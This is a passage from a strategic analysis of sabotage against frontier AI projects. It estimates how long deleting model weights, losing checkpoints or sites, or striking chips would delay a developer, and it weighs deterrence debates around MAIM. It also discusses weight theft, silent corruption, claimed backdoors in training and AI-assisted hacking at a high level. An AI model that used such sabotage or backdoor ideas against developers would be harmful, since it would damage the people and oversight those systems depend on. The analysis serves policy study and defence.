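days of research. Over the 125-day delay, falling from four times to three times costs 31 days. If the newest model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive and the fallback 1.4 times, the loss is eight days. A developer that took the staff's estimate at face value and had no AI at all would lose 94 days, but that would mean losing every older model and being unable to use anyone else's.

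These losses would not simply add to the delay. The cluster would spend much of the 125 days repeating calculations, which would take the same time whoever wrote the software. Anthropic argues that progress depends largely on how many experiments a developer can run. Repeating the training would already have taken chips away from experiments.

Losing the model's labour would matter most while staff were repairing systems. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. If a recovery involved thirty such faults and one team handled them one at a time, doing without the model would add roughly two months.

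An older model might not be a close substitute for the lost one, because models have improved quickly. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks rose from about 26% to 76%. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before customers did. The model most useful for a developer's research can therefore be an unreleased one, of which the developer may hold only a few copies.

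Engineers who rely on a model to write their code might also struggle to rewrite lost training software quickly without that model. One Anthropic employee said in the same article that they had last written code about five months earlier. This reliance would matter only if attackers destroyed the software as well as the weights, which is difficult when many engineers have copies on their machines.

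### Fallback models

The developer could fall back on its previous model, since a model in service usually has copies in several places. Customers could keep using it, and many might not notice the loss.

A developer that had also lost its older models could download one with published weights. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best private models by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January.

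Four months may understate the gap. Epoch AI compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

In April 2026, Moonshot's published model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, scored 158.2. Their margins of error overlap, so the real gap could be smaller or considerably larger. A published model at that level could write code and generate training data while the developer rebuilt its own model. The developer could run the published model on its own chips, without sending confidential research to another company.

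Renting a rival's best private model would give better results, if the rival agreed. A commercial developer might accept the loss of secrecy for a few months, but a government project on a classified network could not.

### Three cases

The next table applies the formula to three kinds of loss. Each calculation assumes the 5 × 10^26-operation model, 29 days of later training and 14 days of testing, plus ten days to secure the systems unless the site is gone.

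In the first case, attackers delete the finished weights but miss a checkpoint saved a week before the main run ended. In the second, they destroy the weights, all the checkpoints and the training data, and the developer needs 30 days to collect and filter the data again. In the third, they destroy the weights, the checkpoints and the computing site, but a copy of the data survives elsewhere. The developer then spends 60 days arranging to use another site and gets half as many chips.

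| Days needed for | Weights only | Weights, checkpoints and data | Weights, checkpoints and site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing systems or finding a new site | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Rebuilding the training data | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Repeating the main run | 7 | 72 | 145 |
| Later training and testing | 43 | 43 | 73 |
| Total delay | 60 days | 155 days | 278 days |

In the first case, most of the delay comes from later training and testing, so a developer can shorten it cheaply by also keeping checkpoints from the later stages. If the developer kept the finished weights in a vault, the delay would be about the ten days needed to secure the systems.

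Losing the data would add less delay in the second case than the data's importance might suggest. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web, and the software that filtered it would survive. Answers that experts had written for the company would be harder to replace. Better training methods could also shorten the delay. If the lost design was three months old and the compute needed for training had fallen at Ho and colleagues' central rate, the main run would take 46 days and the total delay would be 129 days.

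The delay in the third case depends almost entirely on how quickly the developer can find chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. Spread over 51 days, that is an average of about 250 megawatts, which few sites could supply at short notice. If the developer already had another cluster of the same size and could move within ten days, the delay would fall to 125 days. If it had to wait a year for a new site with 200,000 chips, the delay would be about 480 days.

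Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Most of the rest already has users, so to get any of it the developer would have to outbid them or persuade a government to intervene. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, which should make it easier for them to move than for a company that built its own site.

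A Chinese project might find it harder to replace a large site. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Strikes on several sites at once would also remove the spare capacity that the third case relies on.

Oscar Delaney counted sabotage as successful if it caused a delay of at least six months. Of the three cases, only the loss of the site would cause a delay that long, and most of it would come from losing the chips. In the second case, with the cluster intact, the delay would reach six months only if the chips ran much more slowly than expected or the developer needed over eight weeks to replace its data.

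### Compared with the gaps between leading developers

A company whose research is intact can still lose its lead during a delay, because the leading developers are close in capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, while the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. They concluded that several leading developers were probably only a few months apart.

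At that rate, a 125-day delay amounts to about 0.19 units, nearly the distance between the first and the tenth model. If a developer with a two-month lead lost its newest model, it would probably fall behind at least one rival until it caught up.

Human judges also see small gaps between models. As of March 2026, models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at Stanford University. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, the lowest of the six companies listed, was 79 points behind Anthropic, which corresponds to about 61%.

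These comparisons cover released models, and the most capable unreleased ones may be further apart. Suppose a developer had an unreleased model a year ahead of any rival's, and attackers destroyed it and every checkpoint. If the developer still had its cluster, data and staff, the estimated 125-day delay would leave it about eight months ahead, unless its rivals had started to improve faster or the lost model had been doing most of the developer's research.

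## What deletion and recovery mean for deterrence by sabotage

A threat deters only if its target expects to lose more by defying it than by giving in. A developer that gave in to a threat against its most advanced AI project would have to stop or change the project. If it carried on and attackers deleted the weights, it would lose about ten days if a good copy survived and about four months if none did, on the estimates above. If *P* is the chance that the attackers destroy every copy, then

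$$\text{expected delay} = 125P + 10(1 - P) \text{ days}$$

For the developer with five copies and a 10% chance of a shared failure, *P* was about 13%, so the expected delay is 25 days. For the secret project with two copies in one building, *P* was 48%, so the expected delay is 65 days. Those probabilities were invented, and both figures assume that the attackers get into the developer's systems. Even so, a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would be very unlikely to stop pursuing it to avoid a two-month delay.

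### Can a threat of delay deter?

Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rely on threats ranging from covert hacking to missile strikes, so their critics have argued about sabotage in general. In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its plan will probably fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough additional harm to leave the rival worse off even if the plan succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, which strategists often consider more reliable than punishment, but Abecassis argues that sabotage is too weak to deter a rival unless it makes failure almost certain.

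He doubts that sabotage can do that. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He has not seen an exercise in which hacking or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is limited. A state that wanted to stop its rival would probably have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much higher risk of war.

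Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, the paper argues that halting one's AI programme is about as bad as having it attacked, since the programme is lost either way. Backups strengthen this objection because a developer that can restore its weights loses less by being attacked than by halting.

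Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. They would tie the threat to especially dangerous activities, above all fully automated AI research (an intelligence recursion). A rival could then comply by choosing a safer method and keep the rest of its programme. A rival that defied the threat would have to spend money and effort protecting itself, which would reveal its intentions. They hope only to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify each other's promises.

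This is a good answer to Rehman and colleagues, because a smaller demand needs a smaller threat. But it does little to make deletion an effective deterrent. If giving up the recursion would slow a developer by a year, the threat of losing an expected 25 days to deletion would not be a reason to do so.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that rivals would believe threats of sabotage. They point out that a developer can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere, and that a state unsure of success cannot threaten convincingly. Such a state also has to fear retaliation. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not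 obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, since a state that acts preemptively does not need to survive a first strike. They add that defending an AI project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind its competitors. That is plausible for protecting chips and power supplies, but keeping a copy of the model on an encrypted drive in a vault costs almost nothing.

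They also disagree about where to draw the line. Abecassis objects that a recursion might go too fast for rivals to notice and respond, and that developers can approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. He would put the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, because rivals could watch for those. At that point there would be no dangerous model to delete. Drawing the line there would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

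Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and argue that a threat need not be precise to deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying exactly what would trigger it, and nobody has taken down the American power grid by hacking. However, the generals were threatening punishment, so their example does not show that a vague threat to delay a rival's AI project would work.

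Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then sabotage American projects, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. If the developer kept its cluster and data, deleting the weights probably wouldn't cause the six-month delay he requires, so his estimate must depend mainly on other kinds of attack.

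### Could AI make cyberattacks more decisive?

Past wiper attacks may be a poor guide to future ones if AI changes what hackers can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects because attackers have struggled to predict what an operation would do, to work within complicated rules on classified information, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents to ease mainly the shortage of experts, which he considers the biggest of the three obstacles.

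Some evidence suggests that this has begun. RAND researchers had earlier found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Just Security reports that leading models scored near zero on expert-level challenges from Irregular, an AI security company, until mid-2025 and 60% by late that autumn. These are tests of skill, and an operation against a defended company also requires patience and secrecy.

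A state with thousands of capable AI agents could search many networks at once for copies of a model, so unrecorded copies would give less protection than they do now. It could also prepare an attack in less time than the 31 months Sandworm spent on Kyiv's power grid. But defenders can use similar agents to look for intruders, and even thousands of agents cannot delete a file from a disconnected drive.

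The harder problem for anyone trying to delete a model is predicting whether the deletion will succeed. The attacker has to know that it has found the last copy, and better hacking only partly helps, because the company itself may not know where all the copies are.

### Strikes on computing power

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how much a state could gain by destroying its rival's computing power. The model focuses on the United States and China and starts with the amount of effective computation that superintelligence would require. Effective computation accounts for better methods as well as more chips, so a method that halves the computation needed for a given ability doubles the effective power of the same chips. The model projects each country's future chip supply and how fast research will improve its methods, then removes some of the chips and calculates how much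 later the country reaches the required amount.

| What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of a country's existing computing power | Very little delay, because the country soon adds more than it lost |
| The leading chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but the benefit shrinks as development advances |
| Both | A similar peak, and the strikes stay effective until later |
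| Both, plus 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delays |

The author roughly summarises the delay as one to five years. Strikes in the last year before superintelligence did not delay it by more than three years in any scenario. The one-year minimum does not seem to apply to attacks on data centres alone, which had very little effect.

The attacker would also need to hit several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. The victim's government could then nearly cancel out the effect of a combined strike on data centres and factories by giving 90% of the surviving chips to its leading developer. If the strike hit only the factories, this reallocation could even leave that developer with more chips than it would have had without the strike.

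These results assume the victim keeps building at the planned pace. The author acknowledges that attacks would scare off investors and insurers, so real delays could be longer unless the government paid instead. The forecast also depends on how quickly AI research speeds itself up, which nobody can yet measure well.

The calculations cover chips and chip factories but not model weights, so they don't estimate what deletion would achieve. They do suggest that losing one training run's worth of computation would matter little to a country adding chips this quickly. That inference is weaker if the lost model was doing much of the developer's research.

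Deletion would matter more after a strike on the chips. Suppose OpenAI lost 90% of its computing power, estimated to equal 1.74 million H100s, along with every copy of a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Repeating the main training run would take about 83 days on all the remaining chips, at the speed assumed earlier. If a copy survived in a vault, OpenAI could spend those 83 days running the model or training a better one.

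### Deletion compared with other sabotage

The next table compares the options using the earlier estimates and the strike model. The chances of success are rough judgements.

| Method | Delay to the victim | Chance of success | How soon the victim would know | Can the attacker repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the weights | About ten days if a copy survives, four months if not | Low if the copies are well separated | At once | Hard, because the owner closes the route and adds copies |
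| Silent corruption | From days to a whole training run | Fair against a new kind of model, poor against finished weights | Perhaps never | Yes, until the owner finds it |
| Stealing the weights | None | High against weak security | Perhaps never | Yes, with each new model |
| Destroying one training site | About nine months if the owner struggles to find chips, much less if it has a spare cluster | High for a state with suitable missiles or drones | At once | Yes, with a growing risk of war |
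| Strikes on data centres and chip factories | Up to about three years if late, longer if early | Low against a nuclear power | At once | Necessary for the longest delays |

Theft matters here too because MAIM is about the gap between rivals. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it reduces the leader's advantage. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Delaney added that China might still fall behind after stealing a model because it has fewer chips to run it on.

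A state that has already broken in usually gains more by stealing a model than by deleting it. An intruder who can delete the weights can often copy them too, and may be able to return for the next model. Deleting them alerts the company, which will search its systems and lock the intruder out, so the state would lose months of access to cause a delay of perhaps ten days. It could copy the model and then delete the original, but that makes sense only if it expects to need nothing more from the company.

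Corruption can delay the victim longer than a failed deletion, and the delay can continue after the intrusion ends because the developer may doubt its own checkpoints. Its drawback as a threat is that it works best when the victim doesn't know about it and so has no reason to change course. A state could avoid this problem by merely claiming to have planted a backdoor, as Delaney suggests China might, though the developer could partly check the claim by recomputing parts of its training.

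### When deletion might still be useful

Causing a short delay is most useful when the attacker needs no more than that. In *Red Kraken*, a war game by the American think tank CSIS, the simulated Chinese attacker targeted ports and the systems that move supplies. It did this more to gain time than to cause permanent damage, since the United States would have to restore operations and decide how to respond. A state about to start a war might similarly want to deprive its enemy of an AI model for a week.

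But the defender would spend most of that week rebuilding accounts and control software, not restoring files, so an attacker who wanted a week's outage would do better to damage the accounts and software than to delete the model.

Even a few days' interruption could matter during an intelligence recursion. Ten days would be about a twentieth of a six-month recursion, a length Hendrycks and Khoja think plausible, and a third of a thirty-day one. But to interrupt the shorter recursion, the attacker would need to be inside the rival's systems already and recognise almost at once that the recursion had begun.

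Deletion could also serve as a warning. It shows that the attacker can get into the company, causes damage the company can probably repair, and kills nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state can use early, mild attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to know who attacked and why. After Shamoon, two groups claimed responsibility on the same day, and Iran denied involvement. Anonymous sabotage may deter if it stops a project, but the victim of an anonymous warning has to guess what to change.

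The warning could also backfire. If the company restored its weights within days, other governments might conclude that the attacker's threats were empty, and the company would be better defended next time.

Deletion makes the most military sense when combined with a physical attack, as the OpenAI example shows. War on the Rocks similarly describes hacking in general as rarely decisive alone but useful for speeding up other operations. The attacker would have to delete the online copies at about the time the missiles landed. Deleting them much earlier would warn the company, and if the attacker waited much longer, the strike might have cut its own connection to the network. A copy on a drive in a distant vault would survive both the deletion and the strike.

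### Do backups steady a rivalry or weaken the deterrent?

People who think the threat of sabotage keeps rivals from racing have a reason to dislike anything that makes sabotage harder. Barnett and Scher observe that this kind of deterrence requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for states to monitor and sabotage one another. One policy Delaney lists for people who prefer MAIM to an American race is to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. He reasons that a worried state is less likely to resort to missiles if hacking works. By the same logic, good backups could make a frightened state more likely to use violence, because they would remove a milder option.

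Other strategists propose making AI projects more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers to argue that a more resilient AI industry would help deter conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes restraint and resilience on both sides instead of threats of preventive war. Mueller and Mazarr are also two of the RAND critics of MAIM.

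Backups are only partly comparable to nuclear missiles on submarines. Those missiles reduced the pressure to strike first because they would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A backup also survives but cannot be used that way, so it reduces what the attacker gains without increasing what the attacker risks.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that each side will struggle to judge the other's progress, partly because better methods can matter as much as chips and data centres, which are easier to count. A state might attack a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one. He describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to attack and decides to go first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without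 mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

Backups help with part of Arnold's problem. If a mistaken cyberattack sets the victim back only ten days, its government has less reason to retaliate harshly, and less reason to attack first for fear of losing its model. But a state may fear that its rival will reach superintelligence and dominate it. Backups don't relieve that fear, and they may deepen it slightly by making the rival harder to slow down.

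Backups of weights probably do more to stabilize a rivalry than to weaken deterrence. They do not hide a project or protect its chips, power or cooling, so a rival could still watch it and disrupt it by other means, including hacking. Backups remove the option of deleting the weights, but that option was unreliable anyway. Dispersing chips to secret underground sites would be much more alarming, because a rival could not see the project or easily reach it.

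A backup discourages an attack only if the attacker knows or suspects that it exists. A developer could announce that it keeps tested copies in several countries, held by different people, without saying where. The announcement would reveal little that spies could not guess, and a rival planning to delete the model would have to assume it was true.
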